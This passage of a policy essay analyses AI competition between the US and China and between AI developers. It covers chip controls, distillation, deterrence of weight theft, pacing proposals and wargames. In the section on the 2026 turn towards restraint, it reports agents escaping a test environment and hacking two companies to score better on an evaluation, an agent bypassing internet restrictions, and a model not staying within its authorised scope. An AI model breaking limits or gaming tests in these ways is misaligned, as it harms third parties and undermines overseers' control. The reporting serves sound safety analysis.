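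Counts of detected attacks can mislead because a more active force also detects a larger share of attacks. Suppose rivals carry out 100 attacks a year and the defender detects 40 percent of them. If persistent operations cut the number of attacks to 80 but raise the detection rate to 60 percent, the official count rises from 40 to 48 even though attacks fell by a fifth.

A dataset published by the Cato Institute (2019) lists 272 major cyber operations between 2000 and 2016, of which 148 were espionage, 89 disruption and 35 degradation (damaging a target's systems). The Cato Institute argues for restraint, with limited operations, shared intelligence and better-protected targets, because it fears that pre-emptive attacks on great powers will cause escalation. Schneider finds some reassurance in war games, survey experiments and large datasets, which suggest that cyber operations rarely lead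 to armed conflict, though in 2019 Israel answered hacking by Hamas with an air strike on the hackers.

Schneider objects that the command never said what success would look like. Preventing every operation is impossible, and having an "operational advantage" does not show that Americans are better off. She adds that continuous contest is expensive. Cyber Command signed $43 million of contracts in 2018, while Special Operations Command manages purchases worth $2 billion. CISAC's *An outcome-based analysis of US cyber strategy of persistence and defense forward* distinguishes American power in cyberspace from the stability of cyberspace, which enthusiasts tend to treat as one result. The United States could become more powerful there while cyberspace became less stable.

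AI could change how much attackers gain from persistence. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), spies will still want continuous access. But a state that breaks into networks only to keep the option of attacking later might have less need to stay there if AI let it carry out the whole attack quickly. If AI also helped defenders make lasting repairs, attackers would gain less from continued contact with their targets.

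### Chip controls

Export controls on chips are the largest American effort to contest China's AI progress directly. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with weaker chips that met the limits, and the United States banned those in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and in August arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

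In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20, if the government received a 25 percent share. Under a Commerce Department rule issued in January 2026, officials would judge export applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to show that they would keep them from military users. Sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and Nvidia's newer chips remained barred.

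The controls have clearly made chips scarce in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. The leading US laboratories' 16-fold advantage in computing power is further evidence of scarcity, although American companies also have far more money to spend. It is harder to say how much the scarcity slows Chinese model development, because distillation closes part of the 13-month US lead that the Institute for Progress would expect from computing power alone.

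Even limited chip sales to China could matter a great deal because it starts with so little computing power. If American laboratories have 16 units of computing power and Chinese laboratories have one, selling China one more unit halves the ratio to 8 to 1, while selling that unit to an American laboratory raises it only to 17 to 1. Supporters of sales reply that China will otherwise buy from Huawei, whose chips improve as its customers gain experience with them. Smuggling and renting chips in foreign data centres also weaken the controls, and export rules do not necessarily cover a Chinese company that uses an American chip in Malaysia over the internet.

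The US chip export controls of 2022 were a policy of denial rather than coercion, because Washington did not offer to lift them in return for a change in China's behaviour. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, an aim China could comply with only by staying behind.

The later loosening of the chip controls did not make them coercive. Washington asked for 25 percent of the revenue, testing of the chips and limits on who could use them. It did not ask China to admit inspectors, accept safety tests or stop any kind of AI research. A Chinese company can pay the 25 percent without changing what it does with AI.

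When the H20 returned to the market, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said another reason for selling it was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. This resembles Nye's entanglement, since a country that depends on American chips has more to lose from a quarrel. But the dependence restrains China only if Washington can still cut off the supply and Beijing lets the dependence grow. Lutnick's public remark gave Chinese officials a reason to prevent that growth.

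### What Beijing's retaliation achieved

China has responded to U.S. chip controls with its own export controls. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in electronics and weapons. The ban did not make Washington withdraw the new rules.

China had more success with rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets in cars, aircraft and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply. In late September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths and on products that contain them. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. At the end of October he and Xi agreed to suspend the ownership rule and the new rare earth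 controls for a year.

Beijing's rare earth controls worked as compellence, whether or not Beijing described them that way. They could do serious harm, which would grow as manufacturers ran out of stock, and Beijing could lift them as soon as Washington gave way. Beijing's demand was specific, and Washington could meet it by restoring the situation of a month earlier. Washington did not give up its chip controls, which it valued more. The episode suggests that a state's ability to deny a rival inputs is limited by the rival's ability to deny it others. It also taught Beijing that threats over supplies can win concessions, which will make later American restrictions harder to impose.

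Beijing's response to the H200 is evidence against offering China chips as a reward. Chinese regulators had already discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing possible security flaws. When Washington approved the H200, Chinese customs officials at first told agents that the chip was not allowed in, according to Reuters. Beijing then prepared to let selected companies buy some. Chinese AI developers wanted the chips, but the government also wanted customers for its own chipmakers. An American offer to relax the controls in exchange for safety inspections would therefore be worth less to Beijing than the companies' demand suggests.

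### Copying a model through its answers

A copier can distil a model without breaking in, by collecting its answers as an ordinary customer. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but American companies object when competitors distil theirs, in breach of the terms of use.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in early 2025, and in February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the copying had continued by less visible routes. Later that month Anthropic published the most detailed accusation, saying that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused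 groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

Anthropic said it linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other firms. It also said MiniMax switched almost half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. These claims are fairly specific, but Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders have to trust a competitor of the accused companies. Such copying is hard to spot because it can be spread over many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, no more than a busy programmer might need.

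The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the American accusations. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier charge in a 2025 *Nature* paper, saying that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The American accusations and DeepSeek's denial could both be true if they concern different models. Critics of the American companies add that those companies trained their systems on other people's writing without asking. That weakens the moral complaint, but it doesn't change whether the copying happened or how much it helped.

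Anthropic's figures do not show how much the copying helped, because they count exchanges and do not measure what a developer learned from them. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are under 1 percent of the total.

### The proposed national AI deterrence strategy

A thief who copies a model's weights also gets abilities that the developer has withheld from the public. No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading American model. But in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

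For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI ranked first in importance among 68 projects. Fourteen experts attended the scoring workshop and rated projects from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4.

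The deterrence strategy ranked first, with an average score of 46.89. That average and the published spread are consistent with nine ratings, made up of four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and one 2. If one expert had given a 4 instead of a 5, the score would have fallen by 10 points and the strategy would have dropped to about sixth place. The runner-up, sharing government intelligence with AI laboratories, scored 46.75, and the experts disagreed about it less. The ranking shows little more than that several well-informed people think deterrence is neglected. The strategy scored 0.18 on cost-effectiveness, against 2.29 for a public library of security guidance, because that measure divides importance by the effort required and the work already under way.

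Gekker and colleagues propose that officials agree on a detailed, mostly secret policy for responding to different hostile acts, and that the government publish a shorter, vaguer declaration, perhaps committing itself to sanctions if a state stole model weights. They want this because the United States has never said how it would respond, private companies own the models, and no office is responsible for deciding on a response. They aim only to make attacks rarer and less severe, and they accept that a declaration could backfire by showing attackers which assets are valuable and poorly protected.

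The Stimson Center (2025) recommends making cyber deterrence in general more explicit. It wants states to regularly publish how they think international law applies to cyber operations, including what they would count as an armed attack, and to prepare lawful, proportionate responses. Such rules would help companies and allies plan, but could also show thieves how far they can go without provoking a response.

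### Whether threats can stop theft

A thief has to compare the value of a model's weights with the cost of an attempt and the risk of failure and punishment. Suppose stolen weights would save a rival $2 billion, an attempt costs $10 million and it succeeds 30 percent of the time. The expected gain is $590 million. If the victim identifies the thief half the time, whether or not the theft succeeds, the penalty must exceed $1.18 billion to deter the attempt. If better security cuts the success rate to 5 percent, the expected gain falls to $90 million and a penalty of just over $180 million is enough. Deterrence by punishment therefore depends on good security, because nobody will believe a threat to impose an enormous penalty for every attempt.

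Gekker and colleagues write that the American government usually knows who carried out a major cyber operation but struggles to prove it in public. After the Sony attack, officials at first withheld their evidence against North Korea, and many specialists doubted them. Nye recounts that the doubts faded after a leak suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed the source. A thief might reasonably expect Washington to let some thefts pass to protect its best sources.

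The best historical test of whether threats can deter theft is the agreement of September 2015, in which Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking to help their companies. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers the year before and was threatening sanctions. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement, while Xi was reorganising the armed forces. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The threats may have produced a year or two of restraint, though some of the apparent restraint may have been better concealment.

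Model weights lose value within months as better models appear, which helps the defender because a thief must keep stealing to stay close to the frontier. Each theft risks exposing the thief's methods and gives the victim another chance to respond. Chip controls reduce the value of a stolen model further, since a thief with few chips can run fewer copies of it. But they also make theft more tempting, because a laboratory that lacks the computing power to train a model gains more by stealing one.

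Threats are much less effective against distillation. Each exchange with the model is trivial, the copiers' accounts look like those of customers, and many people do not regard the practice as theft. The obvious penalty, banning the copier's models from the American market, would also hurt the American firms that use them. Developers can close accounts, limit how much of a model's reasoning customers see, and share the signs of copying with each other, as Anthropic did, but the copiers then open new accounts. This is the constant contact Fischerkeller and Harknett describe, except that companies carry out most of it and the developer cannot end it without closing its business.

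A mutual promise not to steal weights would also favor the United States, because most leading Chinese developers publish theirs, which leaves less for American spies to take. China would be giving up a useful kind of espionage for little gain, so the United States would have to offer something else in return, such as chips.

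## Deterrence and competition between AI developers

American AI companies cannot lawfully hack each other or bomb each other's data centres, so a company that wants to stop a competitor has to change what the competitor expects to earn. Doing this before the competitor invests is deterrence, and taking its customers afterwards is direct contest.

### Building capacity before a rival arrives

The economist Michael Spence argued in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977) that a firm can keep newcomers out by building more capacity than it needs, because they will expect it to flood the market if they enter. Avinash Dixit objected in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980) that this threat is credible only if the firm would earn more by using the spare capacity than by leaving it idle once a newcomer has entered.

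Suppose customers will buy Q units at a price of 100 − Q. A unit costs 40, of which 30 pays for capacity and 10 for running it, and a newcomer must also pay 150 to enter. If neither firm has built anything, each produces 20 units and sells them at 60. The newcomer makes 400, which covers the 150, so it enters. But if the established firm builds capacity for 36 units first, the newcomer's most profitable output is 12 units. The price is then 52, and the newcomer makes 144, less than the 150 it must pay to enter. It stays out, and the established firm sells its 36 units at 64 and earns 864.

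The newcomer can believe the threat because the established firm has already paid for the capacity. Each unit now costs it only 10 to run, so it earns more by selling all 36 than by cutting output to let the newcomer in. If it had only announced the capacity, each unit would still cost it the full 40, and it would earn more by building 20 units and sharing the market.

### When a follower gives up

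In a research race, a follower may give up when it is only slightly behind. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* how this happens when the firms can see each other's progress. The follower knows that the leader will speed up whenever it does, so it would be spending money on a race it cannot win. Once it leaves, the leader can slow down. But if the follower can leapfrog the leader by making a discovery before the leader notices and responds, it has a reason to stay, and both firms keep competing hard.

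Suppose staying in the race costs a follower 40 and the prize is 100. The follower stays if its chance of winning is above 40 percent, so to make it leave, the leader must lower that chance below 40 percent and convince the follower that it has done so. Suppose the leader claims that the follower's chance is 30 percent, and the follower thinks its chance would be 60 percent if the leader were bluffing. The follower then leaves only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the claim is true.

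| Situation | Chance of winning the follower needs |
|---|---|
| Cost 40, prize 100 | 40% |
| New safety rules add 20 to the cost | 60% |
| A free model from another firm cuts the prize to 60 | 67% |
| The runner-up also earns 30 | 14% |
| The follower has already spent 30 of the 40 | 10% |
| The prize is 400 | 10% |

AI developers are mostly in the situations at the bottom of the table. The large ones have already bought or rented enormous data centres, many investors expect a very large prize, and a model that comes second still gets customers. A leader would have to make its rivals' chances look very poor to drive them out.

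### How long a lead lasts

So far, AI developers that fall behind have had little reason to give up. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times by early July 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

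The figures count models, so they record a change of lead even when a company replaces its own best model. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI led for more than six months with two models, o1-mini from September 2024 and o1 from December, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook them at the end of March 2025. Some changes are also too small to be sure of. OpenAI's o3 retook the record sixteen days after Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a score of 147.1 against 144.6, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

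A company that leads for six months has not shown its rivals that they cannot catch up. Chinese developers trail by seven months on average and are still competing. A lead that a developer keeps in-house does not discourage rivals, because they cannot see it.

If AI research keeps accelerating as METR found it had at Anthropic, a follower without the same acceleration would find leapfrogging much harder. By November 2026, though, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 shared the top of the index.

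### Whether spending on computing power deters anyone

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year. OpenAI's is growing about threefold, so if Anthropic meant its spending to make OpenAI retreat, it has not worked so far.

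When two developers match each other's spending, they mainly increase what each can lose. If each spends 20 for an equal chance at a prize of 100, each can expect to gain 30. If both double their spending, their chances are still equal, but each can expect to gain only 10. Neither will then want to quit, because only winning the prize can recover what it has spent. Heavy spending by a leader can also persuade investors that the prize is larger than they thought, which makes it easier for the follower to raise money.

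Data centres are only partly the kind of commitment Dixit had in mind, because a company that falls behind can rent its chips to competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, suggested that SpaceX, which owns the Colossus 2 data centre and the company behind the Grok models, should probably give up and "serve the compute". An owner that can do this is easier to drive out of the market, and its threat to fight is less convincing. Even a huge data centre also soon looks ordinary, and so deters rivals less, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

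High costs seem to discourage smaller firms. In 2024 the founders of three start-ups, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, moved to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and the companies they left stopped trying to build leading general-purpose models. Other firms may never have started, and nobody can count them. But a company with state support may keep competing even when its chances are very poor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A Chinese government that wants a domestic supplier has reasons beyond profit to support Huawei.

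### Whether fewer racers would be safer

If spending did drive followers out, both the leader and the public might gain. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms spend more on speed, and the risk that AGI proves catastrophic rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects that achieving AGI would do it more harm than good.

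Having more rivals could weaken a firm's incentive to adopt safety measures, partly because each measure then reduces total risk by less. Suppose a measure lowers the chance that a firm's own AGI causes a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and a catastrophe would hurt every firm equally. The measure helps only if that firm builds AGI first, so it cuts the total risk by 5 points with one equal rival and by 2 points with four. It slows the firm by the same amount in both cases.

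The result supports letting leaders deter entry, but only to the extent that catastrophe is the main worry. A single leader could charge more, and its staff would hold the kind of power that Katzke and Futerman fear. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a broader lesson about incentives, market structure and public policy, which governments can influence without choosing a winner.

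### Open weights as direct contest

A company that publishes its model's weights takes customers from competitors. Anyone can then offer the model at little more than the cost of running it, so developers of closed models can charge extra only if theirs are better or easier to use. This is direct contest because the release lowers the leading developer's income however that developer reacts. Once the weights are public, the release cannot serve as a threat, because the company cannot withdraw them if the leading developer gives in.

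An open release can still deter other companies. A developer that planned to sell a closed model of about the same quality loses most of its prize, as in the third row of the table. Open weights may therefore put more pressure on the companies in the middle than on the leader, whose newest model has no free equivalent for some months.

The leader can respond by racing further ahead, cutting prices or asking for rules. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, warns about the last of these and treats Amodei's safety proposals as protection for established companies. Amodei wants the federal government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The piece compares this to makers of brand-name drugs designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market.

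A safety rule can deter entry whatever its supporters intend, so the size of the burden matters more than Amodei's motives. If the rule adds 20 to every developer's costs, the follower in the example needs a 60 percent chance of winning instead of 40 percent. A rule that discourages weak competitors may still be worth having if their models are dangerous, especially if they publish the weights.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

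Some developers have made safety commitments that depend on their competitors' progress. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In February 2026, it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development").

Competitors could infer from the old pledge that Anthropic might stop regardless of what they did. As in the RAND model, its restraint would give them a reason to hold back if they thought the shared harm from racing was high, and an easy chance to win if they thought it was low.

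The new condition threatens nobody and offers competitors little. It depends on how far behind they are, not on how safely they work. If a competitor slowed down, an Anthropic pause would become more likely but not guaranteed, while speeding up would rule one out. The condition would also rarely be met while the median model's lead lasts seven weeks.

In "Our updated Preparedness Framework" (April 2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective.

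This could deter a competitor from dropping safeguards first. Suppose the competitor gains 10 a year in sales by dropping a safeguard while OpenAI keeps its own. Once OpenAI drops its safeguard too, the gain disappears and the added danger leaves the competitor worse off by 4 a year. Over one year, the competitor loses by going first only if OpenAI follows within about 3.4 months. But OpenAI said only that it "may" adjust, and a promise to stay more careful than the competitor would let the competitor keep part of its gain.

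In Schelling's terms, the clause is closer to a warning than a threat, because OpenAI would have a commercial reason to relax its safeguards anyway. Such clauses could also start a race by mistake if two developers had them and each lowered its safeguards because it thought the other's were worse than they were. Outside inspection would reduce this danger, since developers would no longer have to guess how good each other's safeguards were.

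### The turn towards restraint in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

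A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's Anca Dragan among the signatories. They asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. According to The AI Daily Brief, they reasoned that competitive pressure keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. They signed as individuals, so the statement did not commit their companies to anything.

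In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a swarm might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could learn little from the models of the time, but that an extra year or two now would let them study systems that actually deceive and cheat.

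He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, whether or not others did the same. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day.

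In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, explains why access matters. It points out that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the company developing it long before customers see it, and it may behave better when it recognises a test.

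Meta did not join the call, although its chief scientist signed it. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns" (September 2026). His position is consistent, since a company can delay its own model without agreeing to a common pace. But it leaves every company to decide how much delay is enough, and the signatories' main argument was that competition distorts that decision.

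In late September, OpenAI again paused work after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training. The company halted other training and testing of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (September 2026). Days later, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

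OpenAI paused in response to its own accidents. The pauses show that a developer will accept some delay when its systems misbehave, even in a close race, but not that it would do so to match a competitor's restraint.

### What the promises amounted to by December

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September with Meta and four other companies, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

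Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators. But Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has kept the full promise, because both have intellectual property to protect. If he is right, Altman's "matching" promise partly worked, since both companies became more open until openness threatened their intellectual property.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build later ones. Anthropic wants other companies to do the same.

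The six-week delay is real but small. The top ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year, so six weeks is worth about 1.6 points, less than the uncertainty in a typical score. But six weeks is also almost as long as the median model stays at the top, so Anthropic might miss one turn in the lead.

If a new generation of models used to take 90 days and now takes 45, a 14-day wait would offset only part of the speedup it is meant to control, bringing the cycle to 59 days. Amodei also suggested that the law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. That would bring the cycle to between 105 and 135 days, slower than before the speedup. Either wait would slow development by less than these figures suggest, because developers could keep working with their older models in the meantime.

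To set a common limit, developers need a shared measure of progress. In November OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Companies could agree not to lower it by more than a certain amount each year. But perplexity depends on which texts the company uses for the test, and it mostly reflects pretraining, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its agents much stronger with further training.

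### Who gains from a slowdown

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set the pace. At the time, Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two straight quarters and was preparing to go public. Karpf argues that the industry should not be allowed to regulate itself.

The rapid turnover strengthens his suspicion in one respect, because a leader that expects to be overtaken within weeks gains a lot if everyone has to stand still. But the same turnover makes it easier to agree on a limit in advance. No company knows which of them will be ahead in a year, so a limit that starts then is fairer than one that starts immediately.

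Anthropic's delay also differs from asking everyone to stop, since its competitors are free to overtake it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's general method as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

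Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that the first reason applies only if China does not pause too, and that Amodei has not explained the second. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

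### When states and firms could enforce restraint together

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent AI companies from agreeing among themselves to slow down. Competitors that agree to produce less usually break the law, and American courts condemn the plainest cases without weighing the reasons. Lawfare published a proposal that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission state in guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research by its overall effects. Congress could also protect responsible cooperation by statute. Without such a change, a company could break a pacing agreement with little to fear, because its competitors could hardly ask a court to enforce it.

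Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose making governments part of the agreement through an "AI cartel," a small group of leading states and companies that would set rules for its members and stricter ones for everyone else. Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states agreed on common rules for nuclear sales. The group began as a way to keep commercial competition fair and later turned to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. India could not buy sensitive technology from the group's members until it won an exemption in 2008.

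Companies have joined such arrangements out of self-interest. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year. Wood producers accept inspections from the Forest Stewardship Council because certified wood sells for more. In the Kimberley Process, which blocks trade in diamonds that finance wars, governments supply customs checks that companies could not carry out themselves. An AI developer could likewise accept limits to keep government contracts or access to chips.

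Vaynman and Volpe designed the cartel to enforce their standards for telling military AI from civilian AI, but their conditions for keeping cheating rare apply to a pacing agreement too. Any advantage a member gains in secret must be limited and short-lived, and the rules must not expose companies' private information.

Suppose a member gains 2 for each week it keeps training undetected and would lose 30 if excluded. Cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than 15 weeks. If AI-driven research doubles the weekly gain to 4, the threshold falls to seven and a half weeks. Embedded evaluators could probably catch a hidden training run that quickly if they had the same access as employees. It is less clear whether they could with the narrower access they had by December 2026. The companies narrowed that access because of the private information that Vaynman and Volpe say a cartel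 must protect.

Their conditions would fail after a single decisive breakthrough, because a company or state that expected to dominate the group would not fear being excluded from it. The cartel therefore suits a world in which leads are short and change hands, as the ECI has recorded since 2024. If pacing is most needed once leads start to grow by themselves, the members would have to build the cartel before then.

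Outsiders are a problem for every cartel, because they gain when the members hold back. If the United States and its companies slowed to half their present pace while Chinese developers kept theirs, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. Chinese progress would probably slow as well, since Chinese developers learn partly from American models. The members could offer chips to outsiders that accepted the rules. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that controlling supplies gives anyone much power over AI, and cite DeepSeek's progress despite the American restrictions. But the shortage of chips in China matters most for the largest training runs, the ones a pacing agreement would have to cover.

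## What players do in simulated AI races

Nobody knows how a government would behave if a rival were about to deploy AI that could overturn the balance of power. Researchers use formal race models to work out what it should do, given certain payoffs, and tabletop exercises to see what people choose in an invented crisis. In these exercises, small teams play governments or companies, and a facilitator tells them the results of their moves, often rolling dice to decide whether an attack succeeds or a treaty holds. Most exercises last a few hours.

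### What an exercise can and cannot show

Players in an exercise can think of options that its designers overlooked. Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials, remarked that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. An exercise can also show how a belief leads to a move, because players have to argue for their choices to each other.

Simulations cannot show how often real leaders would make the same choices, since players do not risk losing real cities. A report on Taiwan war games carried by The Republic of Agora (2024) describes twelve games in which China's invasion force faced defeat. In seven of them the Chinese team recommended using nuclear weapons, and three of those seven ended in a global conflagration. According to the report, these results cannot be used to infer the probability of nuclear use.

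If one side attacked the other in 6 of 17 games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 62 percent. A thousand more games would narrow that range, but they would still measure only how these players behave under these rules.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game about the race to advanced AI. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge started it as a free-form role-play and gave it fixed rules in 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

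Two teams usually play the United States and China, and two play companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team takes up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among AI projects. The most advanced projects lead to radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep their actions secret. The facilitator then resolves everything at once, using each team's scores for money, soft power, military power and cyber power.

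The evidence on what happened comes largely from the facilitators' memories. They filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games. For the 2024 study, the one author who had run no games gave each of the other three a summary of their own forms. Those three separately wrote down the patterns they had noticed, then sorted their notes together. Because they had designed the game and compared experiences for years, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

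In the reported games, companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves. In nearly every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the chance to wait, and no team ever waited out of concern for safety. Real developers have since been more careful. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI was not about to deploy the last and most powerful system in a race, so a developer in that position might still act as the players did.

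From the early turns, teams used cyber operations to steal or sabotage each other's research, and these operations were often decisive near the end. In "quite a few games" the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In one, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close and launch a joint cyber operation to halt its project or steal the result. A few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the runner-up attacks because it sees the leader's success as a threat to its existence, and they came to regard a treaty protecting every government's autonomy as essential. Such a treaty would provide the assurance that a deterrent threat also needs.

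They also found that building up military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest one reason is that rivals can see armies grow, while a team can build cyber power in secret. That supports letting a rival see some capabilities, though the players also seemed to think that hacking broke fewer norms than using troops.

Cooperation was rare and usually came late. When teams did agree to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply or cheat. The more effort the parties had put into verification, the harder it was to cheat. Usually at least one team with large AI resources cheated. This can happen even when most teams are honest. If each of four teams kept its word 80 percent of the time, all four would do so only 41 percent of the time.

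### What the rules and the facilitator decided

Some of these patterns came from the players, and others were partly built into the game.

| Pattern | What may explain it |
|---|---|
| Governments regulate too late | The designers let companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| China nationalises AI companies more easily than the United States does | The American team has to pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or the courts |
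| The runner-up attacks near the end | The victory conditions reward power, and players know that the session is about to finish |
| China is at least as careful about safety as the United States | None of the in-person games took place in China, so the players were mostly imagining Beijing |
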